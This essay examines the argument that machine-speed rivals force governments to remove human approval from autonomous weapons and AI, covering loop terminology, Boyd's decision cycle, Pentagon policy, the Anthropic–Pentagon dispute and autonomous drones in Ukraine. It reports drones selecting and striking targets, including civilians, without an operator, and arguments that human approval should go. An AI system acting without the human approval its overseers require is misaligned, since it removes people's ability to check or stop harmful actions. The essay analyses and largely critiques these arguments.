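# The argument that machine-speed rivals force us to remove human approval

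## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Armies, security firms and governments use machines that can act on their own, and many still require a person to approve important actions. Some people argue that they must drop this requirement, because if a rival lets its machines act without approval, whoever waits for approval will lose. They have made this argument about missile defence, computer security and war as a whole, and recently about advanced AI in government and business.

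Suppose a hospital runs an AI tool that searches its software for security flaws. At two in the morning the tool finds one, writes a patch and puts it in a queue for an engineer to approve. An attacker's AI has found the same flaw and needs ten minutes to turn it into a working attack. If the hospital waits for the engineer, the attacker may be inside before anyone has read the patch. If the hospital lets the tool install the patch without review, the flaw is fixed in time, but a bad patch could take down the patient records. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, describes the general problem and argues against waiting in some settings, where a review that felt prudent in 2020 can now be "the step that ensures we lose".

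### In, on and out of the loop

With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves the particular action, as when the hospital's tool waits for its engineer. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as if the tool began installing the patch and gave the engineer a minute to cancel. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can step in before the action takes effect, so the patch would be live by the time the engineer heard of it. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* mentions machines that would have neither a "Confirm" nor an "Abort" button, which would put the human out of the loop. A person in the loop has a "Confirm" button, and a person on the loop has an "Abort" button.

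In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) traces the loop vocabulary to a 1965 review for NASA and urges the Pentagon to drop it, because whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how one defines the loop. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, steering and deciding when to switch the system on. If the process is holding speed and distance, the same driver is only on the loop. Writers in War on the Rocks would also consider abandoning the phrases, which in their view falsely imply continuous human oversight. Most of these problems can be avoided by naming the action that needs approval, such as a particular shot or patch, as opposed to the earlier decision to turn the system on.

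CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in US policy on autonomous weapons. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

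Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The match is inexact because a homing missile that nobody steers after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose its target, and that person may choose a whole flight of aircraft as targets in one decision.

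The same machine can also belong to different classes at different times. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. According to Just Security, the drone could run the whole mission by itself but reportedly operates with a human in the loop, by design and operating procedure. Removing approval from such a weapon might take little more than a change of orders, and an outsider could not tell from the airframe which orders a rival had given.

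### Machine speed, tempo and matching

*Machine speed* means action faster than a person could review it, so the term is vague until someone specifies a time. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to judge an AI system's target recommendations. That is enough time to press a button but far too little to check the intelligence behind the recommendation, so whether it counts as machine speed depends on how much checking the approval has to include. In the hospital the limit is ten minutes, which an engineer could perhaps meet if at a desk but not if asleep.

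Time also determines whether a person on the loop has any real power. According to another piece in The Cove, supervision lets a machine run as fast as defence requires, but in a high-tempo engagement the supervisor will often be too late to intervene. If nobody could use a veto in time, the human is out of the loop, even if the system is officially described as supervised. Some commanders have nonetheless seen supervision as the way to gain speed. DiNapoli records that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American air defence, told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from "in" to "on" the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance", and to keep people for the choices that are ethically theirs.

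*Tempo* is the rate at which one side presents the other with new situations, relative to the other's ability to respond, so it differs from speed. The Five Coat Consulting Group's *Tempo* quotes a US Army manual that defines it as speed and rhythm "with respect to the enemy", and gives the example of the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the coalition dictated the pace of the march on Baghdad. The US Marine Corps' *Being Faster*, a chapter of its tactics manual, describes speed and time as the means of creating tempo. In its example, a repair team that returns a damaged vehicle overnight is faster, in its effect on the enemy, than one that takes two days, though neither team decides anything in milliseconds. A gun that fires within a second of spotting a drone is very fast, but its owner may have no tempo if the enemy picks the time and place of every attack.

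*Matching autonomy* means removing human approval because a rival has removed it or is expected to. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired US Army general Ross Coffman describes a weapon that detects movement with an AI-enabled sensor and fires automatically, and says that America's adversaries are developing such weapons. An army would be matching autonomy if it responded by letting its own guns fire without human approval, but not if it bought the same sensor and left the firing to a soldier.

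Using AI to work faster is separate from giving up human approval. Task & Purpose reports a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that American forces used AI in striking 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, about 21 an hour. Former commanders said AI sped up the analysis of when and where to strike, and US military leaders maintain that people still make the final decisions.

### The five premises

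Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rivals act, or soon will, without human approval.
2. Speed of decision settles the contest.
3. Human approval costs the decisive time, and no lesser change, such as supervision with a veto, saves enough of it.
4. Losses to the rival would exceed the losses from one's own machines' errors.
5. No agreement to slow down is available.

Therefore human approval must go.

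Advocates seldom spell out all five. The Cipher Brief essay comes closest, but it leaves out agreements. It starts with the decision cycle described by the American strategist John Boyd: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The essayist argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, and that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling". Coffman makes the stronger claim that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are all aiming to replace people.

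The most quotable statement of the premise about speed comes from the 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins". But he mostly meant speed of learning and adoption, which a force could increase while still having a person approve every shot. In the same passage he called for measuring cycle times and adoption rates, and in the next he called for putting new AI models into service within 30 days of their public release.

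The third premise claims that approving each action has serious drawbacks and that nothing short of removing the person would avoid them. The second claim is easy to overlook. The Cipher Brief essayist supports the first with a dilemma. Reviewers who independently redo the machine's work lose much of the time it saved, while those who don't are approving what nobody has verified, which delays the force without making it safer. Even if that is right, an advocate still has to rule out less drastic options, including a veto, advance approval for a tightly drawn class of targets, and a machine that acts alone only when the action can be undone. The essayist does not try to rule these out, and recommends slowing the system or narrowing its scope where that would make review genuine.

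Hegseth's memorandum also contains a blunt form of the fourth premise, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend. Stated more carefully, the premise is that removing human approval would reduce the harm a rival can do by more than it would increase the harm from one's own machines. This can be false even if the rival is terrible, because removing approval might not reduce the rival's harm enough.

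In 2023, the United Nations set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reported in the summer of 2026 that the core goals remained unmet, partly because states disagree about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon. This history isn't enough to establish the premise, which is true only if no useful limit could be agreed, even one much more modest than a ban.

The premises about speed and the disadvantages of requiring approval are empirical, and tests, exercises and past engagements can provide evidence about them for one kind of task at a time. The comparison of losses is partly empirical, but it also requires a judgement about how to weigh, for example, a lost ship against an airliner shot down by mistake. The claims about what rivals do and what they would agree to depend on the rivals' choices, which can respond to one's own. A government that drops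 approval because it expects its rival to do so gives the rival a reason to expect the same of it.

### A narrow version and a broad one

The argument has a narrow version, which covers some defensive tasks where the attack arrives faster than a person can respond, and a broad version, which covers war, security and government in general.

Something close to the narrow version is already American policy. The 2023 directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions from that review include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that the weapons select and engage equipment and not people. A statement from the think tank CNAS (2015) reported that at least 30 countries had supervised defences of this sort,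 and gave speed as the first reason for taking a person out of the targeting decision. All of these systems keep a human on the loop, who does not approve each shot but can veto it. This practice does not go as far as the five-premise argument, which also needs the veto to be inadequate.

Scale AI, which sells such systems, makes the broad version of the argument in *Agentic Warfare*. The paper extends the worry to command, sensing, targeting and battle networks together, and warns against entering "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset". The retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain use the term "hyperwar" for what this would lead to, a war in which human decisions are almost absent from the decision cycle.

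Many who use the argument take a position in between. The Cipher Brief essayist denies making a "blanket case for autonomy" and would set different rules for reversible actions, such as patching an isolated system, and irreversible ones, such as a lethal strike. The Pentagon does not openly endorse the broad version for lethal decisions either. CNN reported that Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

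Evidence for the narrow version does not by itself support the broad one. A missile takes the same time to reach a ship whether a person or a machine ordered the launch, so the case for an automatic defence does not require the rival to have removed human approval from anything. An agreement to keep people in the loop would not slow the missile down either. The broad version, however, depends heavily on the premises about rivals' conduct and about agreements, and successful interceptions are not evidence for either premise.

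Speed also matters differently in a campaign than in the defence of the ship. The ship must be defended before impact, and a response that comes a second late is useless. A campaign lasts for weeks, and if an order takes a day to carry out, an hour spent reviewing it may make little difference. NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre for the study of command and control, associates speed with "the sensor and the shooter" and tempo with the higher levels of command, where it holds that shortening the decision itself changes nothing.

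*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) points out that Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and the Patriot air defence missile run on fixed if-then rules. They have had tragic accidents, but engineers could trace the causes afterwards. Newer systems learn from data, and nobody can reliably predict what they will do in conditions unlike those of their training. Developers now propose to use these newer systems well beyond air defence. The older systems' record against a small class of targets does not establish an error rate for the newer ones, and without that rate nobody can make the comparison of losses that the fourth premise requires.

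## From Boyd's decision cycle to the Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The premise that the faster decision-maker wins owes much of its appeal to John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel behind the decision cycle. Writers on military AI often cite the cycle as though it established the premise. Boyd's early work supports something close to it, but only for duels between two fighter pilots, and his later work is mostly about how to make an opponent misunderstand what is happening.

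### How the loop works

Boyd flew F-86 fighters in the Korean War, and the loop began as an account of dogfights. Each pilot has to see what the other aircraft is doing (observe), work out what it means (orient), choose a manoeuvre (decide) and fly it (act). Suppose one pilot takes four seconds to do this and the other takes six. After twenty-four seconds, the faster pilot has made six moves and the slower one four, and some of the slower pilot's moves were responses to a position the opponent had already left. Boyd concluded from Korea that pilots who completed the steps faster than their opponents gained a decisive edge, according to *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025).

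In lectures and briefings between 1976 and 1995, Boyd extended the loop from the cockpit to whole campaigns, and orientation became its most important part. Orientation is the picture of the world that a person or organisation uses to interpret new information. A pilot's picture comes from training, past fights and the habits of their air force, as well as what the radar shows now. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, quotes Boyd's view that orientation shapes "the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act".

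Johnson distinguishes the "simple" loop of the textbooks from the "real" one that Boyd presented in 1995. In the simple loop, a commander finishes each step before starting the next, then begins again. In the real one, the steps overlap and affect each other. Orientation influences where the commander looks and which reports seem worth reading. It can also guide action without a separate decision, as when an experienced driver brakes before thinking. Because the commander observes the results of each action, they can treat the last decision as a hypothesis and revise their understanding of the situation if it failed.

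An advocate of autonomy could cite that shortcut from orientation to action and argue that if the best pilots already skip the deliberate decision, a machine that skips it is doing nothing new. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Boyd's theory requires a pause for reflection before every act. But an expert's reflexes come from a picture of the situation that the expert can revise mid-fight after noticing that something is wrong. A machine that cannot revise what it learned in training will keep acting just as quickly on the old picture.

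Confusing an opponent can matter more than cycling quickly. Suppose a general has one reserve brigade and sees tanks massing near a northern bridge. The tanks are decoys. The general sends the brigade north, and the real attack comes in the south, where the first reports look like a diversion because the general already expects the main attack in the north. A faster staff would only have sent the brigade north sooner. Boyd thought the real advantage lay in disrupting the adversary's orientation in this way, until the adversary sank into what Raska quotes as "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, and chaos". A rapid series of unexpected moves can cause this disruption, so speed still has a place in Boyd's mature theory, alongside deception and surprise.

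Raska's history of air combat also shows that a force can improve its decision loop without removing anyone from it. Over Vietnam, American pilots had patchy radar coverage and a missile, the AIM-7 Sparrow, that succeeded less than 12 percent of the time. In 1969 the US Navy started Top Gun, a programme of realistic practice fights, and performance improved dramatically. The practice presumably made pilots quicker and also improved their judgment of what they saw, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

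### The faster loop wins, and objections to it

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, thought the popular reading of Boyd was misleading and found it throughout the discussion of military AI. That reading keeps only the lesson about dogfights: whoever completes the loop faster wins, so anything that slows the loop is a liability. People who talk of "outpacing" an adversary's loop assume that the adversary sees the same information and reasons about it in the same way. They also neglect timing. A side can cycle so quickly that its decisions no longer respond to what the adversary is doing, when waiting for the moment of greatest advantage would have been better.

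Daniels also doubts that the loop scales beyond the duel it came from, which is the most serious objection to the broad version of the argument. Unlike a dogfight between two pilots with few inputs, a war involves thousands of people and machines in loops of different lengths, each depending on the output of others. If one of them passes on a bad observation and the rest act in haste, the mistake spreads before anyone corrects it.

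The mature reading also has weaknesses. Johnson records critics who find the loop too abstract, unoriginal and of little use for managing a nuclear crisis or an insurgency, and some who call its borrowings from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics pseudoscience. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy, not a tested model. If they are right, the loop is not evidence that either the faster side or the better-oriented side wins.

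Johnson goes further, arguing that AI cannot reliably even complement people in understanding a strategic environment. That judgement was about the machine learning of 2022, and the case for human approval shouldn't rest on it. The more lasting worry, which Raska shares, is that a machine trained on past data may quickly give its users a confident interpretation whose basis they cannot inspect. If each side uses several such systems, Raska expects a "digital fog of war" in which commanders struggle to tell what is happening.

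White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, thinks the loop is turning into a straight line. In White's account, machines first merge observation and orientation into recognition. The F-35 fighter's computers, for example, combine radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor, which the pilot no longer has to assemble. Machines then move from recognising to anticipating, for instance by using an enemy's past movements and supply routes to estimate where it will set up defences days later. Finally, anticipation and decision merge into a prediction with a confidence score, and the machine acts whenever the score passes a preset threshold. White calls this "predict-act". The person sets the conditions for action in advance instead of deciding each time whether to act.

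White's existing examples include Aegis, Israel's Iron Dome, the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, and Ukrainian drones that complete an attack by themselves under heavy jamming. But "predict" covers very different tasks here. Predicting where a missile in flight will be in two seconds is largely a matter of physics, and engineers can check the predictions against test firings. Predicting that a fleet is about to attack means guessing the intentions of people who may be trying to fool the machine, and there may be few comparable cases to check the guess against. A score of 95 percent could therefore be close to meaningless for the fleet even if it is trustworthy for the missile.

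White recognizes the danger. He wants commanders to require near-certain confidence scores in a murky crisis but accept lower ones in fast defensive fights. He would also have the machine default to restraint when its confidence is low, and have staffs reconstruct the reasoning behind its plans by hand at random intervals. A reader commenting on the essay objected that automated recognition is only better-curated observation, and that it may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up. The reader added that a confidence score reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that may be years old. This seems right, so raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent gives little protection against a model that assigns 99.9 percent confidence to a false conclusion.

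### How the loop became a case for autonomy

Thomas Adams argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, a 2001 essay in the Army War College's journal *Parameters*, that people would lose their place in military decisions whether they liked it or not. Adams expected weapons to become too fast, small and numerous for people to direct, with more data than anyone could use to intervene. The forecast concerned complexity as much as speed. It did not depend on what a rival would choose, because an army with enough of these machines could lose track of its own.

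Robert Work, deputy secretary of defence under President Obama and briefly under President Trump, focused on what rivals might do. Rodriguez, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, quotes him asking "how would we respond?" if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. The analyst Paul Scharre raised the same question on the podcast and described an incentive that means militaries "have to go faster to keep up".

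Work left the question open. In 2016 he told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in Robohub's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016), that for life-and-death decisions "there will always be a man in the loop". Five years later, Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) linked his view of future war to making "algorithmically aided decisions faster", which still leaves a person deciding. Work's question is useful because he admits in it that the faster decisions may be bad. If a bad shot at an incoming missile wastes an interceptor, the defence can fire again, but a bad decision to move an army can lose a campaign, so a rival that makes such decisions quickly may help its enemy.

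Frank Kendall, who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon in 2016, had a different reason to expect faster rivals. In remarks reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he said that American forces take care not to kill civilians, that he did not expect every adversary to do so, and that whoever worries less about it can "make decisions more quickly". On this account, the rival is faster because it has skipped a check. Any army could do that without AI, and an army that matched the rival's speed by doing the same would make more of its errors. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the general problem the "Terminator Conundrum", and asked when people would want to cross that line and who would want to cross it first.

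Allen and Husain gave the idea its most ambitious form in *On Hyperwar*, published in 2017 in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Husain ran an AI company at the time. They expected hyperwar to shrink the decision cycle to nearly nothing, with machines coordinating many actions at once in a way no human staff could. This extends the claim from a weapon that fires by itself to a war that largely runs by itself. That step looks small if a war is a very large dogfight, as Boyd's simple loop implies, but it is enormous if Daniels is right about scale.

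Hill and Gerras (2026), professors at the Army War College whose essay dates from 2024, give the most detailed support for the premise that requiring human approval is too great a disadvantage. They dispute the idea that people and machines together must outperform either alone. They compare officers who face too many machine recommendations to Lucy in an episode of *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up and ends up stuffing them into her hat. Hill and Gerras predict that such officers will also improvise. The officers may bundle dozens of recommendations into one approval, accept them without scrutiny, or change the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. Human approval then becomes a formality, and every delay leaves the decisions still in the queue more out of date. Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal machines acting without human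 intervention are "probably inevitable".

The psychology is plausible, but the conclusion depends on nobody being able to slow the flow of targets. That is true under missile attack, but not in the argument's main example. An Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, an AI system that reportedly picked bombing targets in Gaza, said there were always "another 36,000 waiting". Those targets came from the attacker's own list. An army working through such a list can slow down or assign more reviewers. It may have good military reasons not to, but the enemy's reaction time does not force the choice.

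The Cipher Brief's May 2026 essay brings together the parts of the argument. The essayist claims that adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than the United States is, and that full human control against a machine-speed adversary "guarantees we lose". The essayist is equally critical of full autonomy without enough testing, because it risks catastrophic errors. The essay also describes autonomy as developing gradually. A laser-guided bomb needed someone to mark the target, a satellite-guided one needed only coordinates, and newer weapons can operate without a person at any step. If people can no longer check what such a weapon does, the essayist argues, responsibility shifts to the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who set its limits.

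"Guarantees" is too strong. Suppose a strike takes an hour: ten minutes to spot the target, twenty to identify it, five for an officer to approve the attack and twenty-five for the aircraft to arrive. If AI cuts the first two steps to nothing, the strike takes thirty minutes. Removing the officer as well cuts it to twenty-five. The officer's share of the time has doubled, from a twelfth to a sixth, so approval looks like a growing obstacle even though it takes no longer. Whether those five minutes matter depends on what the target can do in them. If the target is a missile that arrives in ninety seconds, a defence that waits five minutes for approval is useless.

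The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Hegseth issued as a memorandum on 9 January 2026, turned part of this thinking into policy. Its slogan "speed wins" mainly concerned adoption, but one subsection bears more directly on autonomy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that this subsection promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" and required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid uses that the law allows, so the government alone decides whether to remove a soldier's approval of a shot. The clause does not itself remove that approval.

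### The missile-defence dispute

The Pentagon had already met resistance from one supplier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had sold to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 and won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon told it to drop all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon.

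Michael tested the restriction with a hypothetical attack. In it, hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, are heading for the United States, and Anthropic's models could help to stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the hypothetical.

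Accounts of Amodei's answer conflict. Albergotti's sources familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the story about asking permission "patently false" and said every draft of the company's contract language would have allowed missile defence. A Washington Post account, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), describes an intercontinental ballistic missile instead of hypersonic missiles and dates the meeting to January instead of early December. In it, a defence official paraphrased Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out", which Anthropic again denied.

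The 90-second figure comes from Michael's interviews in March. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had described a missile barrage with 90 seconds to respond, and that Anthropic's side said this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". He added that 20 people in the room could confirm it. His account on the *All-In* podcast, as SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports it, does not mention the call. In that account, the company responded to the missile example with "OK, we'll give you an exception for that", and then made another exception for a drone swarm.

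Michael later said under oath that the exchange took place on 4 December 2025, and that Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of their restrictions. The passage the judge quotes from his sworn account does not mention missiles. Anthropic may have offered a standing exception for missile defence and said that other exceptions would need a call, and Michael may have merged the two. That would reconcile his sworn account with the company's denial, but what he told Pirate Wires would still conflict with it. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over military operations beyond its usage rules.

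Both sides accepted that a machine could shoot down the missile. Albergotti reports that Amodei told Hegseth in February that Claude could be used to automate missile defence, and even in Michael's least flattering account of Amodei, nobody proposed that a soldier approve each interception. The dispute was over a supplier's permission to use its product, which a government can settle months before an attack. That permission was also purely contractual. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, so failing to phone Anthropic would not have stopped an interceptor.

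The hypothetical is nonetheless a good example of the narrow version of the argument. Michael had in mind Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, part of which would operate in space. Its software would have to tell warheads from decoys and choose a weapon within the 90 seconds. Michael said that a human operator might be unable to tell the objects apart by eye, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it takes place in space against something "trying to get you". If the software classifies the objects correctly, waiting for human approval would cause a serious delay for very little benefit.

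Michael then drew a much broader conclusion. He told the podcast that "exceptions doesn't work" because he could not foresee everything the military might need from AI over the next 20 years. This is a reasonable complaint about contracts that list permitted uses one by one, but it concerns the time taken to renegotiate a contract, which a shorter decision cycle would not reduce. A rule for a whole class of uses, such as defence against incoming missiles and drones, would solve much of the problem. Michael rejected that kind of line too, writing in an email reported in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) that "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". Yet his missile example is persuasive because it is defensive and endangers few bystanders, and he also said that the Pentagon was developing procedures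 that would adjust the level of autonomy to the risk.

SecurityWeek reports that Michael saw Anthropic's limits as an obstacle to giving drone swarms and underwater vehicles greater autonomy, in competition with rivals such as China "that could do the same". This is the argument about matching rivals in its anticipatory form, and it leaves open whether Chinese forces are in fact building for machine-paced war. In public, the department was more cautious. Its chief spokesman said in late February that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, and a senior official told the Washington Post that a human would remain in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons.

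On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to address the risk of sabotage by an adversary, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the department had other suppliers.

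Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond what the statute behind the designation allowed. She noted in her order that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language, saying "we are very close here".

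The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said that it disagreed and was considering further review.

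## Whether rivals really act at machine speed, and who says so

Emil Michael warned about what China could do with autonomous swarms, and Ross Coffman warned about what four countries are aiming to do, but neither described what a rival's machines do now. The best evidence on that comes from the war in Ukraine, where investigators can take captured machines apart.

### What the drones in Ukraine decide

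Most drones in the war in Ukraine have a pilot. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) reports that Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day. Most of the drones both sides build are first-person-view models, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more.

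Autonomy usually comes in the last stretch of the flight. The pilot finds a truck and locks the drone onto it, and software then steers the drone into the truck even if jamming cuts the radio link. A human therefore chooses the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone. Russia's Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood plane, began this way. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, all the mass-produced versions carry such software, and Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone. The software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Still, Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

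The Russian V2U goes further, and CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems. Those from October and November had no modem or other link to an operator, only a small Nvidia computer running image-recognition software that searches for targets. CSIS also describes seven V2Us that left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. An operator may have been involved in that attack, since drones recovered after that date still had modems. The later drones are stronger evidence because an operator had no way to control them in flight.

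On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a group of about six Molniya drones that were not transmitting and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. On the drone's unencrypted computer, Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target it was trained to recognise. People had chosen the petrol station, and the drone selected what to hit there. It was apparently aiming for propane tanks, and it missed. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

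This account depends on Ukrainian officials, who have good reason to publicise Russian attacks on civilians and the American chips in Russian weapons. Reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other wrecks, but the article did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. The general description of these drones is therefore better supported than the details of that flight.

Ukraine has tried the same thing. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a manufacturer's account of ten quadcopters sent toward the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered. There was no video of what they attacked. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, so the Ukrainians inferred that the quadcopters had killed them.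 Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) quotes the manufacturer calling it a test that never went into wider use. Company representatives at the same event said the Ukrainian government bans AI in the final stage of an interception. But according to Meduza, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, so any ban must have exceptions or have loosened.

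Some Russian drones do act without human approval, as the argument's first premise claims. But they are weak evidence for the rest of the argument, because Russia seems to have removed the operator to defeat jamming, not to save time. A propeller plane that flies tens of kilometres to a petrol station is in the air for many minutes, long enough for a person to choose the propane tank if the video link survived. Jamming gives an army a reason to want autonomous drones even if its enemy has none, but the army has other options. Many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control and cannot be jammed by radio, though it adds weight and shortens the drone's range.

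Ukraine also did not have to match the Molniya's autonomy to stop it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that police, National Guard and interceptor crews shot down the AI version over Zaporizhzhia, although jamming no longer worked against it. They used the same types of interceptor that had brought down 43 percent of all the Molniyas Ukraine destroyed in March.

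Russia's weapons are far less autonomous than the ones it has planned. The drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, including a large drone called Grom that would direct up to ten small ones and reassign their tasks in flight, but in 2024 it could show only an updated airframe. CSIS found no confirmed use of such swarms, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Ukrainian swarms also remain immature and still operate under at least one pilot's control, according to Steckler, although Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) reported that drones had chosen for themselves when and how to attack.

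### What China has written, bought and fielded

The evidence for the premise in China's case comes much more from writing. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 report for CNAS, made this case famous. Kania found that certain thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) anticipated a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people can no longer think fast enough to keep up with decisions in combat. She concluded that the PLA "could prove less adverse" to taking people out of the loop, but she also expected it to value collaboration between people and machines and to worry about controllability. NZ Herald reported that she acknowledged much of the research was speculative.

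Retellings tend to drop these qualifications. "Some officers expect people to fall behind" becomes "the PLA will remove people", and then "the PLA is removing people". Officers in many armies write about wars they expect, and some of what they write never becomes doctrine or weapons. American officers have written much the same about hyperwar while their own government kept its rules on human judgment. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that Chinese theorists use "algorithmic warfare" to mean war that depends on people and machines working together, and that they expect autonomous systems to replace front-line troops gradually. That expectation is closer to the American fear, but an officer in the rear could still approve the shots those systems fire.

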